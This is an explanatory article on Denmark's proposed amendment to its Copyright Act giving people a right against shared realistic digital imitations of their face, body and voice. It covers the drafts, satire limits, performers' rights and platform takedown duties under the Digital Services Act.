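# Denmark's deepfake bill: a right over one's own face, body and voice in copyright law

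## What did Denmark propose, and what has become of the proposal?

Denmark's deepfake bill would amend the Danish Copyright Act to make it unlawful to share realistic digital imitations of a person's face, body or voice without that person's consent. It would also give performing artists and entertainers a matching right against imitations of their performances. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in the Folketing, the Danish parliament, on 8 October 2026, with a proposed starting date of 1 January 2027.

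It is not clear whether the Folketing has since voted on the bill. A Danish bill must pass three readings and receive royal assent before it becomes law. On the day the bill was introduced, Stampe only hoped that it would take effect at the new year, according to *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), a report in the Danish tabloid B.T. Olson, a partner at the law firm Zacco, already writes of a law and a "new deepfake regime" in *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (2026), a sponsored article of 7 December, but that wording is not evidence of a vote. The bill is best treated as pending until the Folketing's record shows one.

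The proposal exists in three versions: a draft that the Ministry of Culture sent out for consultation in July 2025, a draft that Denmark notified to the European Commission that autumn, and the bill of October 2026. Much of the published commentary concerns the two drafts and may not apply to the bill.

### Why "copyright over your own face" is a loose description

A deepfake is a digitally made or altered image, video or sound recording that realistically shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Most deepfakes are now made with artificial intelligence (AI), but a clip that someone edits by hand in ordinary software also counts if the result is realistic enough.

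Copyright protects works such as novels, songs, films and photographs. For a limited time, the author of an original work alone controls who may copy it or make it available to the public. In copyright law, making a work available to the public means publishing it or sharing it beyond a private circle. Authors can sell or license their control over a work, and these sales and licenses make up most of the copyright economy.

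Neighbouring rights are in the same statute as copyright but protect something other than an author's work. A violinist who records another person's concerto has no copyright in the concerto, but has a neighbouring right in the performance. Personality rights protect a person's identity, dignity or privacy, whether or not the person has created anything, and traditionally they are not transferable. Denmark has no general statute on personality rights; its protection of a person's image comes from scattered provisions and from court decisions.

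The Danish proposal would require a person's consent before anyone makes a realistic digital imitation of them available to the public. A photographer could still publish a genuine picture of a stranger in the street, so far as other rules allow it. The popular description of the plan comes from headlines such as The Guardian's *Denmark to tackle deepfakes by giving people copyright to their own features* (2025), and it is inaccurate. Nobody is the author of their own face, and the proposal would not make anyone its owner in the way that a novelist owns a novel. The Guardian's report also describes a clampdown on the creation of deepfakes, but the proposal regulates only sharing.

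The proposal has two parts. The general protection (section 73 a in the July 2025 draft) would cover every natural person's physical characteristics, such as looks and voice. The performers' protection (section 65 a) would cover artistic performances. This second part is much more conventional, because performers already hold neighbouring rights, but the Danish Ministry of Culture also wanted to extend protection to more performers. Existing protection covers performances of literary or artistic works, so it excludes entertainers who perform no such work, such as jugglers. In the letter that accompanied the July draft, *Høring over udkast til lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* (2025), the ministry explained that these entertainers would get the same protection as musicians and actors.

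The general protection is unusual in a copyright statute because it is in substance a personality right. The European Parliament's research service classed it as one in a briefing on the draft (EPRS, 2026). Three Danish lawyers at the firm Gorrissen Federspiel also had difficulty with the word "copyright", which they put in quotation marks in their guest post *Deepfakes* when they asked whether one can have it in a person (Mathiasen, Stilhoff and Bay, 2025).

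### The rules Denmark already had

Several existing rules could apply to a deepfake. Three are in the Danish Criminal Code's chapter on offences against privacy and honour. Sections 264 d and 264 e belong to the part on privacy. Section 264 d makes it an offence to pass on, without justification, messages or pictures that concern another person's private affairs, or pictures of the person in circumstances that they can obviously expect to keep from the public. Section 267, on defamation, covers statements and acts that are liable to injure someone's honour.

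Marketing law covers commercial cases. Businesses must follow good marketing practice, and one that shows a recognisable person in an advertisement without asking will normally have broken that duty, whether the picture is real or fabricated. Data protection law is broader, because a picture or recording of an identifiable person counts as personal data and the person can in many situations demand its erasure. But the General Data Protection Regulation exempts purely private activity and leaves room for journalism and free expression, so the outcome in a given case can be hard to predict.

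Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires those who use an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. A properly labelled deepfake complies with the article even if the person in it objects. The disclosure duty does not bind people who use AI in a personal, non-professional capacity, who account for much of what circulates on social media.

A deepfake could already be illegal in Denmark if it was intimate, defamatory or an advertisement, but politicians wanted a rule against the imitation itself. The bill descends from a two-page political agreement, the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025). In it, the parties sought a clear legal basis that anyone could use to have realistic imitations removed from social media and other services that store users' content.

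The press has mostly illustrated the problem with intimate images. AP's *Denmark eyes new law to stop AI deepfakes* (2025) begins with Marie Watson, a Danish video-game streamer. In 2021 an unknown Instagram account sent her a holiday photograph from her own account, with her clothes digitally removed. She told AP that she burst into tears, "because suddenly, I was there naked."

Watson's case is a strong argument for doing something, but it is not the clearest example of a gap in the law, because a fabricated nude is about as close as any deepfake can get to what the criminal provisions on private pictures cover. The case does show a practical weakness. A prosecution needs an offender, and Watson's was an anonymous account. A person in that position will often care less about punishment than about getting the picture taken down, which requires persuading a platform that it is illegal. EPRS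 noted that a user who reports content under the EU's rules has to explain precisely why it breaks the law. That is easier to do by citing one plain rule than by choosing among five that might apply.

Stampe's experience is a better example of the gap. She told B.T. that someone had turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She also mentioned Karsten Hønge, a Socialist People's Party politician whose likeness had appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. Fakes like these need not contain anything sexual, and they don't sell anything. If the words attributed to the politician are wrong but not dishonourable, the defamation rule may not help either.

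### The agreement of June 2025

On 24 April 2025, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, then culture minister, announced that the government would invite the parties of the Folketing to negotiate a ban on distributing manipulated content. The date comes from *The Danish Copyright Act*, a note on Mondaq by the Danish law firm Bech-Bruun. On 26 June, the three governing parties (the Social Democrats, Venstre and the Moderates) signed an agreement with the Denmark Democrats, the Socialist People's Party, the Conservative People's Party, the Red-Green Alliance, the Social Liberals and the Alternative.

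Engel-Schmidt said the aim was to give everyone a right to their own body, facial features and voice, and the government believed the law would be the first of its kind in Europe, The Guardian reported. In the agreement itself, the parties made a more political argument. They reasoned that phone apps can now produce convincing manipulated material in a moment, and that people will soon be unable to tell it from genuine material. Because people absorb pictures and video so quickly, a fake may leave them with a false belief or a general doubt about what is real. The parties feared that false statements attributed to real people could at worst become a problem for democracy. They were also concerned about performing artists, whose voices and looks almost anyone can now copy. The agreement does not mention intimate images, which dominate the press coverage.

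Under the new rules, people who share a deepfake would not be fined or imprisoned, although a victim might claim compensation under ordinary Danish law. Platforms could be fined for neglecting their duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU regulation on what online platforms must do about illegal content. The parties accepted that the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a deepfake blocked for Danish users could remain visible abroad. They also made the plan subject to EU law and Denmark's human rights obligations, and satire would remain lawful.

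### Two missed starting dates and an election

The Danish Ministry of Culture sent its draft, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, out for consultation on 7 July 2025 and asked for replies by 21 August. It expected the law to apply from 31 March 2026. The draft also contained some routine changes to copyright law, such as a power for the minister to make rules on digital communication with the tribunal that settles licensing disputes.

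Denmark next had to notify the EU of its draft, because member states must submit draft technical rules, including rules aimed at online services, to the European Commission and to one another before adopting them. They must then normally wait three months. The procedure is known as TRIS, after its database. Denmark notified its draft in the autumn of 2025, and the Commission replied with comments on 3 February 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), a news item from an EU advisory service. By then the original starting date could no longer be met, and the notified draft had 1 July 2026 instead.

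On the same 3 February, the Danish Prime Minister's Office issued *Status for lovforslag mv. 2025/26* (2026), an updated list of the bills the government still meant to introduce that session. The list included the copyright amendment, marked "Mar I", which apparently stands for the first half of March. Denmark then held a snap election on 24 March. With so little time left, the ministry most likely never introduced the bill, in which case only a plan and a finished draft lapsed with the election. The list alone cannot confirm this, since the ministry could have introduced the bill in the last weeks before the vote. Even then the bill would have lapsed, because under the Danish constitution an election ends every bill that the Folketing has not finally adopted.

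Neither of the traditional blocs won a majority in the election. Levy (2026), in *Mette Frederiksen takes the lead, but with no majority*, counted 84 seats for the left-leaning "red bloc", 77 for the "blue bloc" and 14 for the Moderates in between, with 90 needed for a majority. The German broadcaster DW reported that, after long negotiations, the outgoing prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, formed a coalition of Social Democrats, Socialist People's Party, Social Liberals and Moderates. All four parties had signed the agreement of June 2025. Stampe, a Social Liberal, became culture minister.

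### How much of the Folketing stands behind it?

Reports differ on support for the 2025 agreement, with some putting it at more than 80 per cent of the seats and others at nine in ten members. The seat counts from the 2022 election favour the lower figure. Readers can work these out from the 2026 results in PolitPro's *Denmark's Parliamentary Election* and the changes listed in Wikipedia's *2026 Danish general election*.

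| Party that signed in June 2025 | Seats won in 2022 | Seats won in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 50 | 38 |
| Venstre | 23 | 18 |
| Moderates | 16 | 14 |
| Socialist People's Party | 15 | 20 |
| Denmark Democrats | 14 | 10 |
| Conservative People's Party | 10 | 13 |
| Red-Green Alliance | 9 | 11 |
| Social Liberals | 7 | 10 |
| The Alternative | 6 | 5 |
| Total, out of 179 | 150 (84 per cent) | 139 (78 per cent) |

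Members sometimes change party between elections, so the figure for June 2025 may differ from the 2022 figure by a few seats, which would not be enough to reach nine in ten. Leaving out the four members from Greenland and the Faroe Islands raises the 2022 share only to 86 per cent.

The nine parties in the agreement lost eleven seats between them in the election, mostly because of the Social Democrats' losses. The Danish People's Party, which was outside the agreement, gained the most, going from 5 seats to 16. Liberal Alliance, which also stayed out, went from 14 to 16.

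In October 2025, Liberal Alliance member Katrine Daugaard submitted a written question to the minister (Danish Parliament's Culture Committee, *KUU alm. del Spørgsmål 26*, 2025). She asked for a response to Professor Bernt Hugenholtz, who had argued that Denmark's idea was sound but its choice of legal framework was wrong. She also asked how protection against imitations could be reconciled with the traditional purpose of copyright. Her question shows the party's doubts about using copyright law, but it does not state a reason for refusing to sign and gives little indication of whether the party would vote against the bill.

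The four governing parties hold 82 seats, eight short of the 90 they need for a majority, and either Venstre or the Red-Green Alliance could provide those eight alone. But the agreement was a two-page document that settled only principles. The five signatories now outside the government are judging a full legal text under a different minister, and Venstre has moved from government to opposition since it signed.

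### The bill of October 2026

Stampe introduced the new bill in the first week of the parliamentary year. It follows the agreement of June 2025, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). It keeps the two-part design, with one protection for everybody and another for performances. Her case for it was close to her predecessor's. She told B.T. that anyone can now make and share a manipulated video with a few clicks, and that this spreads misinformation and makes people doubt what is genuine. A central aim is to get social media companies to remove unlawful imitations quickly. She conceded that satire would be hard to distinguish from abuse, and she expects the courts to settle where the line falls.

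The new year is the proposal's third starting date, after 31 March and 1 July 2026. The new date gave the Folketing twelve weeks from the bill's introduction to complete all three readings.

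## What would be unlawful, and what would still be allowed?

In both drafts, the general protection is a single sentence, section 73 a(1), which covers realistic digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics. Most of what that sentence means is set out in the explanatory notes, which Danish courts consult when they interpret a statute.

The finer details come from these two drafts, and the October 2026 bill may differ from either. The European Commission received the later draft, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, on 31 October 2025, according to the date on the notification message, Kulturministeriet's *Act amending the Copyright Act* (2025).

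### What counts as a realistic imitation

In both drafts, an imitation is realistic if people could confuse it with a genuine depiction of the person. According to the Danish Ministry of Culture's July notes, the rule would not cover an otherwise lifelike figure with neon green skin and pink eyes, a person's face on an alien, or a person in a recognisable fantasy world. Discreet fangs or elf ears might not be enough to exempt an imitation. A digital portrait in the style of a drawing or painting would be exempt, however good the likeness, because nobody would take it for reality. Even a very cruel cartoon would therefore remain lawful under this rule.

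"Digitally generated" covers the output of simple editing tools as well as AI. The rule does not cover stage performances by human impersonators or tribute bands, because they are not digital. It also does not cover a genuine recording with a misleading caption, because the recording is not an imitation.

Physical characteristics include movements as well as looks and voice. Imitating just one of these is enough if that alone could cause confusion, which the ministry thought possible for certain distinctive voices. The bill does not protect companies' names or trade marks.

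The rule covers only sharing with the public, so a person may create a deepfake of a friend and show it at a private party. In its notes on performers, the ministry reasoned that the harm comes from publication and that production alone does not call for protection. However, section 264 e of the Criminal Code, on identity misuse, already punishes the unjustified production of sexual material that improperly manipulates another person's appearance, even if the maker doesn't share it.

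Section 264 e also punishes people who pass on manipulated material, and its preparatory notes expressly mention deepfakes, such as a video edited to include the victim's face. Existing Danish law therefore covers more than the political debate might suggest. But a conviction requires intent and improper manipulation, while section 73 a requires neither. Someone who forwards a fake believing it is real would still break section 73 a, but would not face a criminal penalty.

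### Would a label be enough?

Rettighedsalliancen, an alliance of Danish rights holders, reportedly worries that an "AI-generated" label could take an imitation outside the protection. The July draft gives good grounds for this worry. According to the Danish Ministry of Culture, the general protection does not cover an imitation explicitly labelled as digitally generated, because such an imitation does not create the necessary risk of confusion.

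This would combine oddly with the EU's AI Act, because a business that labelled its deepfakes, as the Act requires, would no longer need consent under the Danish rule. It would also leave out harms other than confusion. A clearly labelled fake nude deceives nobody but may humiliate the person shown just as much, and that person would have to rely on section 264 e or another existing rule.

The *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* softens the ministry's position on labels. A clear label now only lowers the likelihood of confusion, so its size and whether viewers will notice it could matter. The change is incomplete, because a passage on satire in the same notes still places clearly marked imitations outside the protection. In the notes on performers, the ministry removed a sentence about labels that had appeared in July.

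Labels are easy to add, but they can be lost when a clip is reposted. If the first uploader writes "AI-generated" in the caption and a second person downloads the clip and posts it without the caption, only the second person may have broken the rule. The bill's final position on labels could matter more in practice than any other part of the definition.

### Consent

Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, which is almost the same wording as in the General Data Protection Regulation. Posting holiday pictures on a public profile does not count as consent for strangers to animate them. Whoever publishes an imitation has to prove that the person it imitates consented.

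A person can also withdraw consent, but only for the future. The Danish Ministry of Culture explained that a clip already on a social network would remain lawful there, but anyone who shared it again after the withdrawal would infringe. In the notified draft, the ministry added a rule for consent given in a contract. An actor who has licensed a digital double may still withdraw consent, but general contract law governs the withdrawal, and the contract does not become void just because of it. Without this rule, film companies would risk losing a double halfway through a production.

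The notified draft also has a transitional rule that was missing in July. The new protections apply to agreements made after the law takes effect, so older licences would keep their terms. The clause is a little awkward because it mentions only agreements, and most deepfakes involve no agreement.

Both drafts allow people to transfer their consent, and the right to use the imitation later, by agreement. Under the general protection, they do not allow extended collective licences, which let an organisation permit a use on behalf of people who are not its members. The ministry considered physical characteristics too closely tied to the individual for such licences.

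### Who has the protection, and for how long

The general protection applies to "all natural persons, including foreign nationals", according to the unofficial English translation in AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025). The performers' protection covers only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It makes no difference where the performance took place.

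An American singer living in Nashville would therefore have no claim under section 65 a if somebody cloned one of her performances. She might have one under section 73 a, because her voice is a physical characteristic and that section has no nationality test. But the ministry described section 73 a as covering imitations that fall outside section 65 a, and it is not obvious whether these include imitations of a foreign singer's performance. Neither section would apply in the Faroe Islands or Greenland, although a royal decree could extend the rules to Greenland.

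Both protections last until 50 years after the year of the person's death, so if someone dies in 2030, they run to the end of 2080. The Danish Ministry of Culture wanted protection to continue after death to spare surviving relatives and to prevent fakes from distorting the public's view of history, but it thought a perpetual right would restrict expression too much.

The drafts make clear who can consent after a person's death only for performers, whose rights pass on under the Copyright Act's inheritance rules. Section 73 a does not refer to those rules, so a documentary maker who wanted to recreate the voice of a farmer who died in 1995 could not tell from the text whom to ask.

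### Performers and entertainers

Performers' existing neighbouring rights do not cover imitations of a performance that don't copy the recording, but section 65 a would. The ministry was thinking especially of tracks on social media and streaming services that contain exact digital copies of singers' voices and compete with the singers' own music. A digital imitation of an author reading from a book would also be unlawful without consent, but an ordinary cover version would not. A fake television interview with a singer would fall under the general protection instead, because it shows her as a private individual.

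Section 65 a is much closer to ordinary copyright, so many of the Act's existing rules apply to it. Performers can transfer the right, and organisations can manage it collectively. Consent follows the established practice for performers' rights, not the stricter four-part formula. Radio and television stations do not need the performer's separate consent to play a published recording that contains an imitation, but this does not apply to on-demand streaming.

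Protection against imitations lasts much longer than protection for real recordings. A singer who releases a record in 1990 has rights in the recording until the end of 2060, 70 years after publication. If she dies in 2050, her right against imitations runs until the end of 2100, 50 years after her death. The ministry counted from death because an imitation usually draws on many performances over a long period, so no single performance can set the start date.

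Entertainers such as jugglers would also gain rights in the acts themselves for the first time, so recording an act or publishing the recording would require their consent. Danish lawmakers considered including entertainers in 1961 but gave up because they could not define the group. The Danish Ministry of Culture now had another reason to include them. A singer who performs a song composed by AI may not be performing a "work" in the legal sense and could then lose protection as a performer, but she would still be protected as an entertainer.

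An act must be artistic to qualify, and that is still hard to define. Signs that it is artistic include planning, rehearsal and an aesthetic character. In July, the ministry also proposed considering whether aesthetics counted heavily in a competition, which might have let figure skaters qualify. It dropped that criterion from the notified draft and instead excluded sports performances with an element of competition aimed at an audience.

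### Satire, and the limit on it

EPRS described satire and parody as excluded "in principle", but the exclusion has a limit. Section 73 a(2) exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. The exemption doesn't apply if the imitation is misinformation that can, in the specific case, cause serious danger to other people's rights or essential interests, including life, health, privacy, reputation and property.

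The clearer the satire is, the more likely it is to be allowed, even if its content would be misinformation when taken by itself. The ministry proposed judging this by the graphic quality, the words and actions, and the setting. In a video, both the picture and the sound must make the satire clear, because many people watch clips without sound or listen without looking. Politicians and other public figures must tolerate more than private individuals.

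The ministry's examples of unlawful imitations include the national police chief encouraging people to take the law into their own hands, a politician accusing a particular person of a crime, and a celebrity urging the public to make specific, significant financial transactions. Harm to reputation would count only if there were a risk of especially serious damage, such as the loss of a job or a major effect on the imitated person's public standing.

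The exemption in section 73 a(2) is narrower than its long list of categories suggests. Satire that nobody could mistake for reality is not a realistic imitation, so it is lawful without the exemption. The exemption is needed only for satire that some viewers might believe, which is also the kind most open to dispute over whether it is clearly satire. The ministry also defined the categories by humour, entertainment or ridicule, and by devices that produce a comic effect. Criticism of power is on the list, but a solemn deepfake that criticises a minister does not seem to fit this definition. Serious drama has no exemption of its own.

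The Danish think tank Justitia argued in its consultation response that the limit creates uncertainty for satire and criticism of power, particularly because Danish law has no clear definition of misinformation. A written question to the culture minister, in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, takes up this objection and also asks whether the government has documented any cases in which deepfakes threatened democracy in Denmark.

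The ministry's notes define dangerous misinformation as untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could endanger or harm other people's lives, reputations, health or property. This definition does not help much, because a realistic deepfake is nearly always untrue in some sense, so the decision depends on the degree of danger. In the notified draft, the ministry added that it makes no difference whether the person who published the imitation knew it was dangerous misinformation. That makes the uncertainty worse for satirists, who would have to judge the danger correctly and could not rely on having meant no harm.

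Justitia has reportedly also warned that politicians could get satire about themselves removed. The drafts partly support this concern, because the "others" whose reputation counts include the imitated person. One of the ministry's examples of serious damage is an imitation that links its subject to illegal or widely condemned acts, which much political satire does. Broad comedy should be safe, but deadpan satire is much more exposed because it works by being briefly believable.

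Stampe, who told B.T. that she respects Denmark's strong satirical tradition, would leave it to the courts to draw the line. That would give satirists little guidance before they publish. The ministry also found no judgment from the European Court of Human Rights that deals directly with realistic digital imitations.

Section 65 a, which covers performers, has no satire clause and no misinformation limit in either draft. It instead uses the exception in section 24 b of the Copyright Act. Folketinget's *Lovforslag nr. L 145*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, set out that exception, which permits the use of works for parody, caricature or pastiche but does not mention satire or criticism of power. The use must also not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests, as it might in a pornographic or racist context. A satirist who clones a singer's voice for a protest song would face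 a different test from one who fakes an interview with the same singer.

The general protection in the July draft had no exception for news reporting, although the performers' protection did. A broadcaster might therefore have needed the victim's consent to show a fake in order to expose it. Section 73 a(4) of the notified draft adds an exception that allows journalists to show an imitation already in circulation if this is necessary to inform the public about current events, but not merely as illustration or entertainment.

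### Stampe's own video

The talking video that someone made from Stampe's profile photograph is a good test of these rules. She told B.T. that the video might have ended with the word "satire" or been on a satire page, but she still found it a violation to see her face and body manipulated.

If the animation was convincing, the first elements are easy to establish. It was a realistic, digitally generated imitation of her face and body, even if the voice was a poor match. Whoever posted it made it available to the public. She did not consent, and a picture on a public profile does not count as consent.

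The word "satire" helps the uploader less than it may seem to. It does not tell viewers that the video is artificial, and those who stop watching early never see it. It also does not make the content satire. A court would have to look at what the fake Stampe said, which B.T. did not report. If the fake said something absurd, the video was probably mainly satire, and the real Stampe, as a politician, would have to tolerate it. If it calmly announced a plausible policy, the satire would be much less clear, so the exemption might not apply. If it confessed to a crime or called for violence, and viewers could believe it, the misinformation limit would very likely apply.

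So the video that Stampe uses to argue for her bill might remain lawful under it. She may already have a simpler claim, because she took the photograph herself and section 70 of the Copyright Act gives photographers the exclusive right to copy and publish their pictures. The uploader could try to rely on the parody rule.

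## How would a deepfake be taken down, and what must platforms do?

Neither draft of the bill contains a takedown procedure. The parties to the June 2025 agreement relied on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which mostly leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU or national laws. Denmark would make unauthorised realistic imitations illegal content, so platforms' existing duties under the DSA would apply to them. According to the agreement published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, the new rules would mainly be used to trigger these duties. A victim would therefore normally start by reporting the imitation to the platform rather than by filing a lawsuit.

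### What happens to a notice

Article 16 of the DSA sets out the procedure, known as notice and action. Every hosting service, meaning any service that stores content for its users, must let people report illegal content electronically. Anyone may do so, not only the person in the deepfake. A notice should contain:

- a substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal
- its exact location, usually a web address
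- the reporter's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse
- a statement that the reporter believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The Danish rule would make the explanation easier to write. Under section 73 a, a victim could state that a video realistically imitates her face and that she never agreed to its publication. She would not have to show that the video was sexual, defamatory or commercial.

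The platform must confirm receipt of the notice, decide on it, and tell the person who sent it what it decided and how to challenge the decision. It must act in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner, but the DSA sets no specific deadline.

A notice can also affect the platform's own liability. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for what its users post as long as it doesn't know that the content is illegal. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove or block the content, or it loses this exemption. But a notice gives the platform this knowledge only if a diligent service could tell that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

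The fake nude of Marie Watson would probably pass that test. The talking video of Zenia Stampe might not, because a platform would have to decide whether it was mainly satire and, if so, whether it was also dangerous misinformation. The October 2026 bill keeps both the satire exception and its limit, according to Euronews. A platform that left the video up could plausibly keep its exemption by arguing that the question needed a lawyer. Consent is also hard to judge, because a moderator can't tell from a clip whether the person in it agreed, though the drafts require the publisher to prove consent.

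A platform that loses its exemption does not automatically owe the victim anything. The victim would still have to sue the platform and show a basis for its liability in Danish law.

### How the uploader can object

A platform that removes or blocks a post must give the uploader a statement of reasons. On all but the smallest platforms, the uploader then has at least six months to complain free of charge through an internal system, and the platform must not decide the complaint by software alone. If the complaint fails, the uploader can go to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court.

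The person who reported the deepfake can use the same routes if the platform refuses to remove it. The post can stay online in the meantime, so delay harms the victim more than the platform.

### Who can fine a platform

A platform that neglects its duties under the DSA can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The parties to the agreement expected that both the DSA supervisor and the European Commission could impose fines, including for ignoring a notice.

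The Danish supervisor's power is limited, however, because national supervision belongs mainly to the country where a platform has its main EU establishment. For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, that country is Ireland. The Commission can also act against very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A Danish victim may complain to the Danish authority, which would normally have to pass the complaint to its Irish counterpart.

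Supervisors are also unlikely to fine a platform for one bad decision. They check whether it meets its obligations, and a platform that reads its notices and gives reasons for its decisions can get a difficult case wrong without breaking the DSA. The threat of a fine is much more credible against a platform that routinely ignores reports.

### No deadline, and filtering only for performers

Stampe wants fast removal, but the proposal sets no deadline and no separate fine for platforms. This is largely because the DSA harmonises platforms' duties across the EU, so a Danish 48-hour deadline would probably conflict with it. The DSA also forbids member states from making platforms monitor everything users upload.

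The United States has a fixed deadline for a much narrower category of content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report if the victim did not consent to their publication, according to *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, a commentary by the Swedish law firm Lindahl. The requirement applies to both real images and AI forgeries. Such a rule would cover Watson's picture but not Stampe's video.

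A short deadline suits intimate images because a moderator can usually recognize them on sight. With political videos, it would put pressure on platforms to delete them before checking whether they are satire. Denmark's proposal covers many more kinds of deepfake than intimate images, but it doesn't guarantee victims of fake nudes quick removal.

Performers might get something close to an upload filter for imitations of their performances. The Danish Ministry of Culture's July 2025 draft applied section 52 c of the Copyright Act to such imitations. That section implements Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes large content-sharing platforms responsible for protected material their users upload. To avoid liability, a platform must make its best efforts to obtain permission and to keep out specific material that rights holders have identified. After a notice, it must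 remove the material promptly and try to prevent new uploads. Large platforms generally block uploads by automatically matching them against reference files.

The ministry acknowledged that extending section 52 c in this way went further than the directive requires. A singer could give a platform the details of a fake track and expect it to look for copies. The general protection is not linked to section 52 c, so a teacher or a politician would have to report each copy.

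### Do platforms act on notices?

The experts Fleck (2025) interviewed in Denmark for *Denmark Leads EU Push to Copyright Faces in Fight Against Deepfakes* all said that takedown requests to large platforms such as Instagram and TikTok rarely work. One of them, Ask Hesby Holm, runs Digital Accountability, an organisation that works on digital rights and the DSA. He called the notice and action duties "very opaque" and said that platforms such as Google had not always acted promptly on complaints.

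Hesby Holm also said that artists had been more successful than ordinary citizens in getting material removed. Thomas Heldrup of Rettighedsalliancen explained to Fleck that platforms such as Meta and TikTok do not recognise personality rights as a basis for removal, so his organisation struggles to enforce its members' rights to their voice and image. He expects a right in the Copyright Act to work better. Heldrup's members would benefit from the new rules, and neither man gave figures, but both deal with removal requests in their work.

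In an experiment described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues (2024) uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X and reported half as copyright infringements and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

The difference is striking, but it comes from a small test of one platform and may not carry over to Denmark's general protection. The copyright reports claimed ownership of a picture, and platforms have handled large numbers of such claims for decades, largely because of American law. A Danish victim would instead claim a right in her own face, and would usually not own the picture or video. A moderator working through a standard copyright form might reject that claim because it identifies no protected work. The DSA requires the same care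 with every kind of illegal content, so any advantage of the copyright label comes from how platforms organise their work.

Meta's own decisions provide clearer evidence that a new legal basis could help. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a case in which the company left a video up because its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery did not cover fabricated conduct. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned that decision on 17 September 2026. Meta had applied its own community standards, under which a victim can lose simply because the company never wrote a suitable rule. Section 73 a would give victims in Denmark an argument that doesn't depend on the company's rules.

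The bill would not settle every case. In April 2026, the Oversight Board took up an eight-second video, apparently made with AI, in which the Hungarian politician Péter Magyar seemed exaggeratedly frustrated about automated campaign calls. Meta had left it up because it did not break the company's misinformation rules, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026). If someone posted a similar video of a Danish politician, the bill's satire exception might well protect it.

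There seem to be no public figures on how often reports of deepfakes in Denmark lead to removal, or how long removal takes. The DSA requires platforms to publish how many notices they receive and their median time to act, but these figures cover broad categories of content. The Danish Media Council for Children and Young People expects the new rules to improve victims' chances of removal and deter some people from sharing deepfakes, according to Karttunen's European Parliament briefing, *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*. Without baseline figures for deepfakes, it will be hard to tell whether the rules have these effects.

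### Taking the sharer to court

Hesby Holm would make creating deepfakes a crime, but the new provisions carry no criminal penalty even for sharing them. Under the July draft, a victim could ask a civil court for money and an order against the imitation. The victim would have to bring and pursue the case, in practice usually with a lawyer.

Section 84 of the Copyright Act already lets courts order the withdrawal, destruction or surrender of infringing copies. In July, the ministry added the power to order that an imitation "be removed from the medium" on which someone made it available. The infringer would normally pay for this, and the court would have to weigh the seriousness of the infringement against the order's effects, including those on third parties.

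This removal clause reportedly excludes hosting services, which include social media. The text of section 84 in the July draft contains no such exclusion, so it would have to come from the explanatory notes or a later version. It is unclear whether the Folketing's Culture Committee has fixed this gap. If the exclusion stands, a court could use the clause against the uploader but not against Facebook, which would be of little help to a victim when the uploader is anonymous.

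The Criminal Code goes further on this point by letting a court that convicts someone of identity misuse or defamation order the material deleted. If the offender doesn't control the material, the court can direct the order at whoever does. The DSA also leaves courts free to order a hosting service to end an infringement, so a victim might still obtain an injunction under Denmark's general procedural rules.

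Performers would have a better claim to money than everyone else. The July draft extends section 83 of the Copyright Act, which provides for payment and damages after an intentional or negligent infringement, to imitations of performances but not to the general protection. Other victims would have to rely on general Danish law, which the ministry expected would let them claim for both financial loss and the violation itself. Those general rules normally require fault, so a person who innocently forwards a convincing fake might have to delete it but owe no compensation.

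### What Karsten Hønge would have to do

Stampe's example of Karsten Hønge and the fake posts about Greenland is a hard test for the proposal. She probably meant the posts that began circulating in January 2025. CIMPLE Explorer (2025), a database of fact-checks, lists a 14 January article by the Danish fact-checkers TjekDet on the false claim that Hønge wanted Russia's help to keep Greenland Danish. *No, Danish MP didn't seek Kremlin's help* (Jones, 2025) reported that Denmark's military intelligence service later attributed the campaign to Moscow. An influencer in a Russian-backed operation had published the fake first, and bots spread it.

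The fake that Jones described, one of the minister's main examples, was a doctored Facebook post with invented text under Hønge's name. Section 73 a would probably not cover it, because a written statement does not imitate anyone's face, body or voice, even with a genuine profile picture beside it. The existing offence of identity misuse, which covers using someone's name and picture to impersonate them, fits it much better.

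If the posts had been realistic videos instead, Hønge would have had to find them, report them separately on each platform and explain why they were illegal. A single notice can list several addresses, but the platform has to consider only the posts it can identify from the notice. If each post took ten minutes to find and report, 300 posts would take 50 hours. He would then have to follow up refusals and look for new copies. Colleagues could help, since anyone may send a notice. Platforms must also give priority to reports from organisations officially designated as "trusted flaggers". The ministry nevertheless said in its July draft that the bill would have no administrative consequences for citizens.

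New copies can appear faster than one person can report them. In September 2026, TjekDet exposed a Facebook page called Dagens Fokus that published false stories about the Danish royal family with AI-generated images. *Utallige falske historier om kongehuset deles på flere facebooksider* (Bjørnager, 2026) reports that similar stories were on many other pages by 17 November.

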